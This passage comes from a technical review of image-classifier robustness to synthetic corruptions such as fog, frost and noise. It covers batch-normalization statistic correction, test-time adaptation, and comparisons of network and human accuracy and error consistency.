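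This pattern fits statistics mismatch well. Training helps where it brings the network's features back into a familiar range, and it helps much less elsewhere. A better grasp of the categories should have given more even gains. Yet, as with Jo and Bengio's filtered pictures, the pattern does not prove that the network's grasp was poor to begin with. The result also calls for some caution because the measure of resemblance, like LPIPS, relies on a neural network's features. Mintun and colleagues got similar results with features from a network of a different design, but both networks were convolutional.

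A related problem is that some test corruptions resemble each other. ImageNet-C, for example, has three kinds of noise, so a method that learns to handle noise gets credit for it three times. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, call two corruptions overlapping if networks that are robust to one tend to be robust to the other. They measure this overlap with a score from 0 to 1. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) uses such scores to build benchmarks, on the principle that each corruption should overlap with the rest to a similar degree.

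### Current methods on several benchmarks

By 2026, researchers were often reporting results on several sets of corruptions. Yang and colleagues do so for a method that changes the network's earliest filters, which respond to simple local patterns. During the first few epochs, or passes through the training pictures, their program compares each set of filters' responses to clean and corrupted copies of the same pictures. It saves the set whose responses change least. It then keeps the more stable half of that set and replaces the other half with flipped or rearranged copies of the stable filters. Training then continues as usual.

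The table gives the mCE of a ResNet-50 on four benchmarks. ImageNet-3DCC is the set with depth-dependent fog. ImageNetV2-C applies the fifteen corruptions of ImageNet-C to newly collected photographs. Mixup is an older method that blends two training pictures and their labels. The "modern recipe" combines stronger alterations with better optimization.

| Training | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar | ImageNet-3DCC | ImageNetV2-C |
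|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.7% | 76.7 | 79.4 | 73.2 | 83.1 |
| Ordinary, filters selected | 74.5% | 72.4 | 78.2 | 71.3 | 79.2 |
| AugMix | 76.2% | 72.8 | 74.8 | 70.3 | 79.6 |
| AugMix, filters selected | 74.9% | 68.1 | 75.4 | 68.3 | 75.7 |
| Mixup | 76.7% | 71.7 | 71.4 | 70.1 | 78.7 |
| Mixup, filters selected | 74.9% | 68.1 | 71.1 | 68.8 | 75.6 |
| Modern recipe | 80.7% | 66.5 | 66.1 | 62.3 | 73.7 |
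| Modern recipe, filters selected | 79.5% | 61.5 | 65.0 | 60.9 | 69.8 |

With ordinary training, selecting filters lowered the mCE by 4.3 on ImageNet-C and by 3.9 on new photographs with the same corruptions, but by only 1.2 on ImageNet-C-bar, which uses new corruptions. When added to AugMix, the method lowered the mCE by 4.7 on ImageNet-C but raised it slightly on ImageNet-C-bar. It also lowered clean accuracy by between 1 and 2 points.

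This does not hold for every model. Filter selection helped VGG19, an older design, more on ImageNet-C-bar than on ImageNet-C, and it helped ConvNeXt, a newer design, about equally on both.

The other training methods in the table did better than Mintun and colleagues' results would suggest. Mixup lowered the mCE by 5.0 on ImageNet-C and by 8.0 on ImageNet-C-bar. Mintun and colleagues had left Mixup out because it also alters the labels, so their measure does not explain its result. AugMix also kept its whole gain on ImageNet-C-bar, but its gain on ImageNet-C was small. The released AugMix network that Rusak and colleagues tested had an mCE of 65 on ImageNet-C, compared with 72.8 in the table, so the two versions were probably trained differently.

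The modern recipe brought the broadest improvement, 9 to 13 points on every benchmark. Part of this reflects better recognition in general, since errors on clean pictures also fell by a fifth. A better grasp of the object classes would produce broad gains like these, but the recipe changes so many things at once that we can't tell which of them was responsible.

Yang and colleagues also tested their filter selection on real bad weather, using networks that label every part of a street scene. They scored each network by the average overlap, in percent, between predicted and true regions. The method raised the scores of six networks on artificially corrupted street scenes by 3.0 to 6.3 points. On real photographs taken in fog, rain and snow and at night, the average score fell slightly for two of the six, rose by 0.1 points for two, and rose by 1.6 and 3.8 points for the others. Results were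 among the better ones in real fog, where five networks gained 0.8 to 3.8 points and the sixth did not change.

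## Experiments that correct a trained network's statistics

In 2020, instead of retraining a network, several groups replaced only its stored averages and variances and left everything it had learned unchanged. If accuracy rises after this change, the corrupted pictures still contained usable evidence, and the network already had features that could respond to it.

### How batch normalization works

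A layer of a convolutional network has many channels. Each channel responds to one kind of pattern, such as a vertical edge, and produces a number for every position in the picture. Batch normalization puts these numbers on a common scale. During training the network processes pictures in batches, and for each channel the layer computes the mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ over all positions in all pictures of the batch. It then replaces each response $x$ by

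$$\hat{x}=\gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}+\beta.$$

The tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The network learns the scale $\gamma$ and the shift $\beta$ along with its other weights. After training, the layer stops computing $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ from each batch and uses stored averages from the training pictures, so the answer for one picture doesn't depend on which others are in the batch.

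Suppose a channel for edges had a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4 in training. Leaving aside $\gamma$, $\beta$ and $\epsilon$, a strong edge with a response of 18 becomes $(18-10)/4=2$. If fog halves every response, the same edge gives 9, and with the training statistics it becomes $(9-10)/4=-0.25$. The next layer then receives a slightly below-average value for what is still the strongest edge in the picture. On foggy pictures the channel's mean is 5 and its standard deviation is 2, and using those statistics brings the edge back to $(9-5)/2=2$.

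Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, recorded a small network's responses to CIFAR-10-C and found that many fell outside the range seen in training. The further the responses in the last hidden layer had shifted, the worse the network's predictions tended to be.

### Re-estimating the statistics

Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, recomputed the means and variances from $n$ unlabelled pictures with the same corruption at the same severity. A handful of pictures gives an unreliable estimate, so they mixed it with the stored statistics:

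$$w=\frac{n}{N+n},\qquad \bar{\mu}=(1-w)\,\mu_s+w\,\mu_t,\qquad \bar{\sigma}^2=(1-w)\,\sigma_s^2+w\,\sigma_t^2.$$

The subscript $s$ marks the statistics stored from training, and $t$ marks those estimated from the corrupted pictures. The estimates get the weight $w$. $N$ is a pseudo-sample size, which means the stored statistics count as much as $N$ pictures would. With $N=0$ the network uses only the estimates, and with a very large $N$ it behaves as it did before the correction.

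In the edge channel example, with $N=16$ and 48 foggy pictures, the stored statistics get a weight of 1/4 and the new ones 3/4, so the mean is $2.5+3.75=6.25$ and the variance is $4+3=7$. The edge's response of 9 then normalizes to about 1.0, roughly halfway back to its proper value. With only 8 foggy pictures, it normalizes to about 0.2.

With $N=16$, mixing in one corrupted picture lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 71.4. With $N=1$, the same picture raised it to 118, which is worse than AlexNet. Eight pictures lowered mCE to 65.0, and 32 did about as well as all 50,000.

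### How much of the loss the correction repairs

With all 50,000 pictures, ResNet-50's mCE fell to 62.2 and its accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 50.7%. The same network classifies 76.1% of clean pictures correctly, so the correction closed

$$\frac{50.7-39.2}{76.1-39.2}=\frac{11.5}{36.9}\approx 31\%$$

of the gap between corrupted and clean pictures. It used no labels and changed no learned weights. Schneider and colleagues tested 25 ImageNet networks, and all of them improved, often by around 10 points of mCE.

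The share of the gap that this correction closes varies with the network and the dataset. Burns and Steinhardt (2021) applied the same kind of correction in *Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness*. Their reported accuracies imply that it closed 50% of the gap on CIFAR-10-C but 23% on ImageNet-C, where they measured a smaller gain than Schneider and colleagues did.

Schneider and colleagues write that differences in mean and variance can "mostly" explain the loss of accuracy. The 31% does not support "mostly". Their other evidence is a correlation. For one feature, they measure the distance between the two sets of statistics by

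$$W^2=(\mu_s-\mu_t)^2+(\sigma_s-\sigma_t)^2,$$

and within a family of corruptions, such as the noises, this distance predicts a network's error remarkably well. But it also predicts the error that remains after the correction has removed the difference. The distance therefore seems to track how strong a corruption is, whatever the way in which the corruption does its harm.

Information loss can account for only part of the remaining 69%. A ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix reached 64.5% accuracy after the same correction, recovering about 14 of the 25 points that the ordinary network still lacked. The pictures behind those 14 points still contained evidence that a network of the same design could use, so at most 12 points were lost because the pictures no longer showed their class.

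*Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (Benz, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) made a similar comparison for single corruptions. Under Gaussian noise of severity 3, a small CIFAR-10 network classified 33% of images correctly, and 62% after its statistics were corrected. A network of the same design trained on this noise reached 88%. The correction thus recovered about half of what training could recover, and the rest required different weights.

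### Fog, frost and the other corruptions

How well the correction works depends on what the corruption does to the features. Burns and Steinhardt point out that it exactly undoes a change of the form

$$x' = a\,x+b,$$

provided that $a$ and $b$ are the same for every picture and every position. The contrast program comes close to this, and so does fog, apart from its uneven cloud. Frost clips bright regions, and defocus blur removes detail that no rescaling can bring back.

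Mehrbod, Vianna and colleagues (2025), in *Test Time Adaptation Using Adaptive Quantile Recalibration*, report results for each corruption at severity 3. The table shows ResNet-50's percentage accuracy with the stored and with the re-estimated statistics. The last column shows the share of the gap closed, assuming the network's clean accuracy was again 76.1%.

| Corruption | Stored statistics | Re-estimated | Share of gap |
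|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | 46.0 | 64.1 | 60% |
| Fog | 46.6 | 62.2 | 53% |
| Gaussian noise | 27.6 | 45.5 | 37% |
| Snow | 35.2 | 47.5 | 30% |
| Glass blur | 16.9 | 32.4 | 26% |
| Frost | 32.1 | 41.6 | 22% |
| Defocus blur | 38.0 | 37.2 | none |

The order fits the explanation fairly well, with contrast and fog at the top. For moderate fog, more than half of the lost accuracy came from outdated means and variances, and the network already had the features it needed. This is much stronger evidence of a statistics mismatch than the frequency experiments provided. It doesn't extend to frost, where most of the loss remained. Schneider and colleagues, who averaged over all five severities, found some improvement on every corruption, including defocus blur.

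The result for fog also depends on the network. Benz and colleagues found that correcting the statistics of a small CIFAR-10 network slightly lowered its accuracy on fog, snow and brightness. The network had little room to improve on at least snow and brightness. Its accuracy on brightness was already within about a point of that of a network trained on that corruption, and the correction lowered it from 90% to 83%. Estimating the statistics from only 32 tiny images also introduces errors.

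The correction also helps explain why some training methods work. Before correction, a network trained on repainted pictures (Stylized ImageNet) was 6.0 points more accurate on ImageNet-C than the ordinary ResNet-50. After both networks were corrected, its lead was 2.4 points. Re-estimating means and variances, without any new learning, could therefore provide more than half of the benefit of that training. AugMix's lead, by contrast, was 9.1 points both before and after correction.

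### Style and content

Style-transfer programs can change a picture's style by replacing the mean and variance of each channel, while the spatial pattern of the responses preserves the picture's content. Benz and colleagues infer that the stored means and variances represent the style of the training pictures, not their content, and that a corruption is in effect a change of style.

They tested this on one randomly selected layer of a ResNet-50. They computed the layer's means and variances for batches of clean pictures and batches with Gaussian noise, and compared the batches over 100 repetitions. Two batches of different pictures had very similar statistics when both were clean or both were noisy. The statistics differed more between a clean batch and a noisy one, even when both contained the same pictures.

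These experiments are weaker evidence than they seem that the statistics don't carry content, because their batches mixed pictures from many classes and most differences in content averaged out. A proper test has to change the mix of classes in the batch.

Burns and Steinhardt re-estimated the statistics on CIFAR-10-C from pictures of only some of the ten classes. The corrected network did worse with fewer classes, and with a single class its accuracy fell below 50%, although the uncorrected network averaged 72% on the full set. If greenness is evidence of a frog, subtracting the new average removes the tint when a faulty camera turns every picture green, but it also removes evidence of frogs when every picture shows a frog. *Channel-Selective Normalization for Label-Shift Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) likewise reports that the correction performs very poorly on the most common class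 in an unbalanced batch.

Correcting the deeper layers caused the damage. When Burns and Steinhardt left the last 16 of the network's 37 normalization layers uncorrected, accuracy stayed high even when all the test images came from one class. Leaving the first layers uncorrected instead did not help. Means and variances thus seem to reflect style in early layers but carry class content in late ones.

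Schneider and colleagues corrected every layer, so their gain does not come only from repairing low-level statistics. They found the largest shifts in the first and final layers of ResNet-50, and suggest that the shifts in the final layers reflect "high-level" changes that the early layers cannot correct. But a late shift may just be an early one passed on. Benz and colleagues corrected one third of the layers at a time in networks for CIFAR-10. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of three of these networks on CIFAR-10-C.

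| Network | Uncorrected | First third | Middle third | Last third | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 73.9 | 83.1 | 77.2 | 73.5 | 84.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 74.0 | 83.7 | 75.6 | 74.5 | 83.1 |
| Wide ResNet | 78.4 | 82.1 | 83.8 | 79.1 | 86.8 |

In the two ResNets, correcting the first third of the layers matched nearly all of the full improvement or slightly exceeded it, while correcting the last third did almost nothing. This favours a low-level cause for these networks. The Wide ResNet gained most from correcting its middle layers. Neither group repeated the test on ImageNet, where simple corrections that work on CIFAR-10 can fail. Correcting only the variance was enough on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet-C it reduced ResNet-50's accuracy from 39% to 34%, and only correcting the mean and variance together helped.

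### Results on uncorrupted pictures

If the correction repairs image statistics, it should help less where the difficulty lies in the objects themselves. Schneider and colleagues tested it on several image sets without synthetic corruptions. ImageNet-A contains photographs on which ImageNet-trained ResNet-50s perform at chance level. ObjectNet shows objects from unusual viewpoints and against unusual backgrounds, and ImageNet-R contains artistic renditions. The table gives ResNet-50's top-1 error in percent.

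| Test pictures | Stored statistics | Re-estimated |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C, each corruption separately | 60.8 | 49.3 |
| ImageNet-R | 63.8 | 59.9 |
| ObjectNet | 78.2 | 76.0 |
| ImageNet-A | above 99 | above 99 |
| ImageNet-C, corruptions shuffled | 61.1 | 60.9 |

The gain on ImageNet-C was about three times that on ImageNet-R and five times that on ObjectNet. Schneider and colleagues conclude from this that the features the network relies on are still present in the corrupted pictures, whereas its errors on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet come mainly from the features it has learned to use.

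The last row of the table weakens the second half of that conclusion. In this control experiment, Schneider and colleagues mixed pictures with different corruptions and severities in the same batch, and the gain almost vanished. The network, its features and the corruptions were the same as before, so the correction failed only because one mean and one variance can't fit both fog and noise. Schneider and colleagues note that ObjectNet's pictures also differ from ImageNet's in many ways at once, so the correction might fail there even if the features were good. A failed correction is therefore much weaker evidence about a network's features than a successful one.

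Burns and Steinhardt showed that correcting a network's statistics can lower its accuracy. They blackened the outer part of each CIFAR-10 picture, leaving the central quarter of its area intact. The uncorrected network classified 65.0% of these pictures correctly, and the corrected one 52.5%. The black border lowered the network's average response, so the correction also rescaled its response to the intact centre.

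Burns and Steinhardt also tested the correction on ImageNetV2, which has newly collected photographs much like the originals, and on Stylized ImageNet. It lowered accuracy on the first from 63.2% to 60.9% and raised accuracy on the second from 7.1% to 10.2%. They take the second result, a relative improvement of 43%, as evidence that the correction works best for changes of style. But the absolute gain is only 3 points, and networks can learn to classify these pictures far better. Each picture has a different painter's style, so a shared correction could hardly do much. We would also expect a small gain if the network depends on texture, which is semantic fragility, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

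### Networks with more or different pre-training

The correction did not help networks trained on far more photographs. Schneider and colleagues tested it on versions of ResNeXt-101. It lowered the mCE of a version trained only on ImageNet from 66.6 to 56.7. For a network of the same design that had first trained on 3.5 billion Instagram pictures, the mCE barely changed, from 51.7 to 51.6. For a larger network with the same pre-training, it rose slightly, from 45.7 to 47.3. The researchers conclude that training on so many pictures can remove the shift in means and variances.

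If so, this simple kind of mismatch occurs in networks trained on a narrow range of pictures, not in image classifiers in general. Outdated means and variances can't explain the many errors that the Instagram-trained networks still made on corrupted pictures. The amount of data may not be the whole explanation, however. Schneider and colleagues also tested networks pre-trained with SimCLRv2, a method that learns from ImageNet pictures without using their labels. The correction improved the mCE of a ResNet-50 from 72.4 to 68.0 but worsened that of a ResNet-152 from 63.7 to 64.2, although neither was trained on Instagram pictures. Nado and colleagues also report mixed results with pre-trained networks.

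### Transformers and test-time adaptation

Transformers usually have no stored means and variances to correct. They use layer normalization, which computes a mean and a variance across all the features at one position of the current picture. If fog weakened all these features by the same factor, the layer would cancel the change, but it would not cancel shifts of individual features relative to one another.

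Networks trained without batch normalization also do poorly on corrupted images. Schneider and colleagues trained one ResNet-50 with group normalization, which relies on the current picture alone, and another with no normalization layers. Their mCEs were 72.4 and 72.0, a little better than the standard network's 76.7 but much worse than the 62.2 it reached after its statistics were corrected. Schneider and colleagues suggest that networks without batch normalization suffer the same shift, but in a form that is harder to correct.

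Mehrbod and colleagues pass 10,000 training pictures through a network and store the percentiles of each channel's values. When corrupted pictures arrive, their method replaces each value with the training value of the same rank, so the 30th percentile of the batch becomes the 30th percentile from training. This matches the whole distribution, not only its mean and variance, and it works with any kind of normalization. The table shows accuracy in percent at severity 3 for two transformers of the same size, one trained on ImageNet alone and the other first trained on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection.

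| Corruption | ImageNet only | Corrected | Larger collection | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | 66.7 | 67.9 | 76.8 | 77.7 |
| Fog | 56.5 | 58.5 | 71.0 | 72.9 |
| Gaussian noise | 39.3 | 43.8 | 62.7 | 63.9 |
| Frost | 30.2 | 35.3 | 34.4 | 41.8 |
| Defocus blur | 42.5 | 44.9 | 51.9 | 55.2 |
| All 19 corruptions | 49.7 | 52.7 | 60.0 | 63.8 |

The transformers gained 3 to 4 points on average, compared with 11.5 for ResNet-50 after the simpler correction. On fog they gained 2 points, compared with ResNet-50's 16. Fog and low contrast had also hurt the transformers less before correction, which would be expected if layer normalization already cancels uniform fading. Frost, however, hurt them badly, and correction helped them more on frost than on fog.

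Part of even this small gain may have little to do with corruption, because the transformer with the larger training set improved by 2.6 points at the mildest severity, where there was much less to repair. Mehrbod and colleagues also got better results on ImageNet when they corrected only the upper half of a transformer's layers. If upper layers carry class content in transformers as they do in convolutional networks, this correction is less clearly a repair of low-level statistics than correcting a ResNet's first layers.

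Most other work on transformers adjusts the learned scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$ of the normalization layers while the network is in use. This is a form of test-time adaptation, which means adjusting a network to the pictures it is currently classifying. TENT, a widely used method from 2020, adjusts $\gamma$ and $\beta$ to make the network's answers on unlabelled test pictures more confident. *The Batch Size Can Be One* (2026) presents a method that adjusts them using one picture at a time.

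*CAMA* (2026) reports that, on the most severe corruptions of CIFAR-10-C, adaptation raised the accuracy of ConvNeXt, a convolutional network with layer normalization, from 69% to 82% with TENT and to 89% with the paper's own method. Before adaptation, the network assigned a quarter of the images to one class, although each class makes up a tenth of the test set. The paper's method reduced that share to 11%. A transformer showed a milder form of the same pattern. Misplaced but still usable features could produce such lopsided answers. However, a method that evens out the answers has an advantage on a test set with equal-sized classes that it may not have elsewhere.

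These experiments are also weaker evidence of mismatched statistics than correcting batch normalization is, because $\gamma$ and $\beta$ determine how much weight each feature gets. Mummadi and colleagues made a network rely more on shape by retraining only these numbers, so a gain from TENT may mean that the network has begun to use different cues. When Mehrbod and colleagues reset the network after every batch, TENT even lowered the accuracy of the transformer with the larger training set, from 60.0% to 54.9%.

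Results for vision-language models differ. In *Mint* (2025), adjusting all the normalization layers in the image encoder gave 71.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, while adjusting only the first layer or only the last block gave about 63%. Rescaling the existing features was not enough in *Uniformity First* (2025), where adjusting the normalization layers raised average accuracy on corrupted images only from 23% to 24%. Small changes to the model's other weights raised it to 27%.

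Adaptation that involves learning also helps on pictures without synthetic corruption. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) reports that training a very large EfficientNet on its own predictions cut its error on ImageNet-A from 16.5% to 14.8%. *Progressive Conditioned Scale-Shift Recalibration of Self-Attention for Online Test-time Adaptation* (2025) reports 52.1% accuracy on ImageNet-A after adjusting a transformer's attention layers, compared with 44.5% for TENT. Re-estimating means and variances had not helped on that set. This makes the newer methods more useful, but when they improve a transformer's accuracy, we can't tell whether fog had only shifted its features or the transformer had been relying on the wrong ones.

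## Comparisons with human observers

Tests with people can show whether a corrupted picture still contains enough information to identify its class, but not why a network failed on it. If people recognize the object, lost information does not explain the network's failure. The network may have failed because the picture's statistics differ from those of its training images, or because its grasp of the class is fragile. If people also fail, the information may still be present, since networks trained on a single distortion have outperformed people on that distortion.

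### Laboratory experiments with twelve degradations

In 2017 Dodge and Karam found that people did better than networks on distorted pictures. According to Geirhos and colleagues, further training on the distortions improved those networks, but not to the human level.

In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues compared people with three networks that had only ordinary ImageNet training: ResNet-152, VGG-19 and GoogLeNet. They ran twelve experiments, one for each way of degrading a picture, with three to six observers in each. They collected 82,880 trials in a darkened laboratory.

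In each trial a small square appeared for 300 milliseconds, then the picture for 200, then a patch of noise for another 200. The noise limits feedback between brain areas, which makes human vision more like these networks, which process a picture in a single forward pass. The observer then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 everyday categories. Observers failed to click in about 2% of trials, and these counted as errors. To get a comparable answer from a network, the researchers added up its probabilities for all the ImageNet classes in each category, so every breed of dog counted as "dog".

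| Human lead | Degradations |
|---|---|
| Little or none | Greyscale; opposite colours at the same brightness |
| Small | Low contrast; power equalisation, which gives all pictures the same strength at each frequency; phase noise, which randomly shifts the striped patterns that make up a picture |
| Larger | Uniform noise; low-pass filtering (blur); high-pass filtering; rotation; three "eidolon" distortions, which scramble a picture's local or global structure |

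*Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the study, gives exact figures for uniform noise with a slightly different set of networks. All the pictures were grey, with contrast reduced to 30%. The table shows accuracy in percent without noise and with a random value between −0.1 and 0.1 added to each pixel.

| Observer | No noise | Noise | Loss in points |
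|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80.5 | 75.1 | 5.4 |
| VGG-16 | 89.9 | 44.0 | 45.9 |
| GoogLeNet | 81.7 | 34.0 | 47.7 |
| AlexNet | 70.0 | 19.3 | 50.7 |

Allowing for the reduced contrast, this noise is equivalent to a standard deviation of about 0.19 on an ordinary picture, which is between ImageNet-C's mildest and strongest Gaussian noise. Adding it took VGG-16 from 9 points ahead of people to 31 points behind. Since people lost only 5 points, most of the pictures were still recognisable, so information loss can explain very little of VGG-16's decline.

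The results for low contrast were different. At full contrast, people, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet all scored between 91 and 94%. As contrast fell, accuracy dropped faster for AlexNet and GoogLeNet than for people, but not for VGG-16. At 1% contrast, when a picture has only three or four brightness levels left, people were guessing, while VGG-16 still got 17.5% right, nearly three times the chance level. The pictures therefore still contained some class information, even though people could not recognise them at a glance.

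When Geirhos and colleagues replaced the low-contrast JPEG images with lossless versions, the networks' accuracy improved, and that of three retested people rose by 2.7 points.

### Frost and fog

The twelve degradations did not include ImageNet-C's fog or frost. The closest was low contrast, since fog also fades the photograph. The noiseless pictures in the table above kept 30% of their contrast, about as much as fog leaves at severities 2 and 3. VGG-16 recognised 90% of them, so fading of that strength was no great obstacle to choosing among 16 categories. Much of fog's harm may therefore come from the cloud it adds to the picture, although telling a thousand categories apart could require details that fading makes harder to use.

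In *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested people on 14 corruptions. Nine came from ImageNet-C, including frost but not fog. The team recruited 7,718 participants online and collected about 70,000 answers on corrupted pictures, again with 16 categories and a viewing time of 200 milliseconds.

Instead of using five fixed severities, they varied each corruption's strength continuously and estimated how much visible information each picture had lost:

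$$\Delta_v=\max(0,\;1-\mathrm{VIF}).$$

VIF stands for visual information fidelity. It estimates what share of the original picture's information a person could still extract from the corrupted one, so $\Delta_v$ runs from 0 for no visible loss to 1 for total loss. If $s(v)$ is an observer's accuracy on pictures with loss $v$, smoothed into a curve, the overall score is the area under the curve:

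$$\hat{R}_a=\int_0^1 s(v)\,dv.$$

The score is the observer's average accuracy when every degree of loss counts equally. For frost, an ordinary ResNet-50 scored 0.429. About 1% of the area under its curve lay above the human curve, and the remaining 0.424 made up 52.1% of the area under the human curve. The human score was therefore about 0.424/0.521, or 0.81. The same calculation gives the other human scores in the table, which shows average accuracy in percent. The last column is for the same ResNet-50 after further training on corrupted pictures.

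| Corruption | People | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frost | 81 | 42.9 | 57.5 |
| Glass blur | 82 | 46.8 | 64.7 |
| Median blur | 84 | 53.2 | 69.4 |

People were nearly twice as accurate as ResNet-50 on frosty pictures. Frost erases detail in bright regions, but enough usually remained for people to name the object. Re-estimating a ResNet-50's means and variances had closed only about a fifth of its accuracy gap on frost. So neither information loss nor a simple shift in those statistics seems to explain most of the failure. A more complicated mismatch could still be responsible, which would be consistent with brief retraining on only about 12,000 pictures recovering 15 points of the 38-point accuracy gap between the network and people.

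These frost scores do not correspond to particular severities in ImageNet-C, whose frost images cover only 44% of the range of $\Delta_v$. VIF also models damage as fading plus random noise. Shen and colleagues consider their corruptions well within VIF's scope, but ice crystals form patterns that could hide an object better than random noise would.

The same experiments suggest that people respond more to the general kind of corruption than to its exact statistics. Human accuracy fell along statistically indistinguishable curves for four types of noise, and likewise for five types of blur. Most networks came closer to human performance on uniform noise than on Gaussian noise. Shen and colleagues infer that networks are sensitive to differences in the distribution of noise that don't affect people. But the networks' results for the two noises differed significantly only when $\Delta_v$ was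 above 0.8, where people's accuracy was also falling quickly. The finding is therefore not evidence of such sensitivity in mildly noisy pictures.

### Error consistency

Two observers with the same accuracy may fail on entirely different pictures. If a corruption had destroyed the evidence in certain pictures, people and networks should both fail on those. Error consistency measures how far two observers get the same pictures right and wrong, beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. It is the statistic known as Cohen's kappa:

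$$\kappa=\frac{\text{observed agreement}-\text{expected agreement}}{1-\text{expected agreement}}.$$

Observed agreement is the share of pictures that both observers get right or both get wrong. If their accuracies are $p_1$ and $p_2$ and their errors are independent, the expected agreement is $p_1p_2+(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$.

Suppose a person and a network each classify 80 of 100 pictures correctly. The expected agreement is $0.8\times0.8+0.2\times0.2=0.68$. If they share 12 of their 20 errors, then both are wrong on 12 pictures, each is wrong alone on 8, and both are right on the other 72. They agree on 84 pictures, so

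$$\kappa=\frac{0.84-0.68}{1-0.68}=0.5.$$

The table shows how the result changes with the number of shared errors.

| Shared errors | Observed agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | −0.25 |
| 4 | 68% | 0 |
| 12 | 84% | 0.50 |
| 20 | 100% | 1 |

Raw agreement can be misleading when both observers are accurate. Two observers with 95% accuracy agree on at least 90% of the pictures, even if they never fail on the same one. In that case, their κ is slightly negative.

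Kappa doesn't depend on which wrong answer an observer gives. If a person calls a dog a cat and a network calls it a truck, they still count as agreeing. Kappa also can't reach 1 when the two observers' accuracies differ. Suppose a person gets 75 of 100 pictures right and a network gets 95. Even if the person also misses all five pictures the network gets wrong, they agree on only 80. The agreement expected by chance is 72.5%, so kappa can't exceed about 0.27.

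### Larger training sets

In the 2018 study each observer saw different pictures, so the researchers could not compare errors picture by picture. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, showed the same pictures to several people and to 52 networks. They used the twelve earlier degradations and added sketches, edge maps, silhouettes, pictures in the style of a painting, and pictures with the shape of one object and the texture of another. The data came from 90 observers and 85,120 trials.

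Networks trained on far more pictures had largely closed the accuracy gap with people. The best now matched or beat people on most of the 17 image sets. They included convolutional networks with fairly standard designs, trained on 14 million to 940 million pictures instead of ImageNet's 1.3 million. Noisy Student, trained with 300 million extra photographs, beat people by a wide margin overall. Transformers did better than convolutional networks when both were trained only on ImageNet, but the size of the training set had the biggest effect.

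So the earlier human lead did not reflect a fixed limit of convolutional networks. The larger training sets may have taught the networks more about the categories, or only made them familiar with a wider range of image statistics. Geirhos and colleagues think it unlikely that CLIP, which was trained on 400 million web images, had seen many of the exact distortions, but they expect it had seen more greyscale and low-contrast images than networks trained on ImageNet had.

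Error consistency improved much less. On twelve of the image sets, including uniform noise, low contrast and rotation, the best networks were more accurate than people, but more robust networks did not make more human-like errors. People were still more accurate on the other five (sketches, silhouettes, edge maps, blurred pictures and pictures with conflicting shape and texture), where a network's accuracy almost perfectly predicted how closely its errors matched people's.

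Part of this contrast may come from how kappa is calculated. As a network improves, the highest κ it could reach rises until its accuracy matches that of people, then falls as it surpasses them. A low κ for a very accurate network is therefore weak evidence that it uses strange cues.

The ceiling can't explain why networks of different designs agreed so well with each other. Geirhos and colleagues suspected that networks trained on similar pictures learn the same shortcuts, meaning cues that work on the training pictures but may fail elsewhere. To test this, they compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with four other networks. The table gives the κ between each pair.

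| ResNet-50 compared with | Sketches | Painted styles | Edges | Silhouettes | Shape and texture in conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| ResNet-50 trained on Stylized ImageNet | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| A small vision transformer | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| BagNet-9, limited to tiny patches | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.44 |

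Two networks with different designs but the same training pictures agreed more than two with the same design but different training pictures, although the difference was small for silhouettes. The transformer also agreed with ResNet-50 more than BagNet-9 did. The training pictures therefore strongly affect which pictures a network fails on. Networks trained on the same pictures might agree because they learn the same shortcuts, but they could also fail on the same unfamiliar pictures because they are calibrated to the same image statistics.

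CLIP and Noisy Student were trained on similar numbers of images, but CLIP's errors were among the most human-like and Noisy Student's were not, so the amount of training data was not all that mattered.

Shen and colleagues' 2024 results were less favourable to networks than those from 2021. None of their 21 networks matched human accuracy over the full range of corruption, although the best three did better than people under heavy Gaussian noise. Blur helps explain the difference between the two studies. Six of the 14 corruptions in the 2024 study were types of blur, and the remaining gap between people and networks was largest on these. In 2021, blur was the only one of the twelve original degradations on which people still did better. On LAION-C, a newer corruption benchmark, the best models match or beat people.

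### Objections to the comparison

Human scores in these experiments understate what people can do. People saw each image for only 200 milliseconds, which makes the comparison with a network's single forward pass more even, but they may recognise more in a noisy picture if they look longer. Geirhos and colleagues accept this and claim only that networks have caught up with human performance at a glance. The short viewing time also makes human failure weaker evidence that a corruption destroyed the class information, though it makes success stronger evidence that the information survived.

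Where people are tested may also affect their scores. Geirhos and colleagues defend testing a few people intensively in a laboratory, where researchers can calibrate the screen, check each observer's eyesight and control the viewing distance. They consider this especially important for low-contrast pictures. Shen and colleagues tested thousands of people online because they wanted to measure an average person's performance, and used qualification tests and sanity checks to exclude careless participants. An online participant with a dim or badly adjusted screen would probably do worse, so the human score for frost from Shen and colleagues is more likely to be too low than too high.

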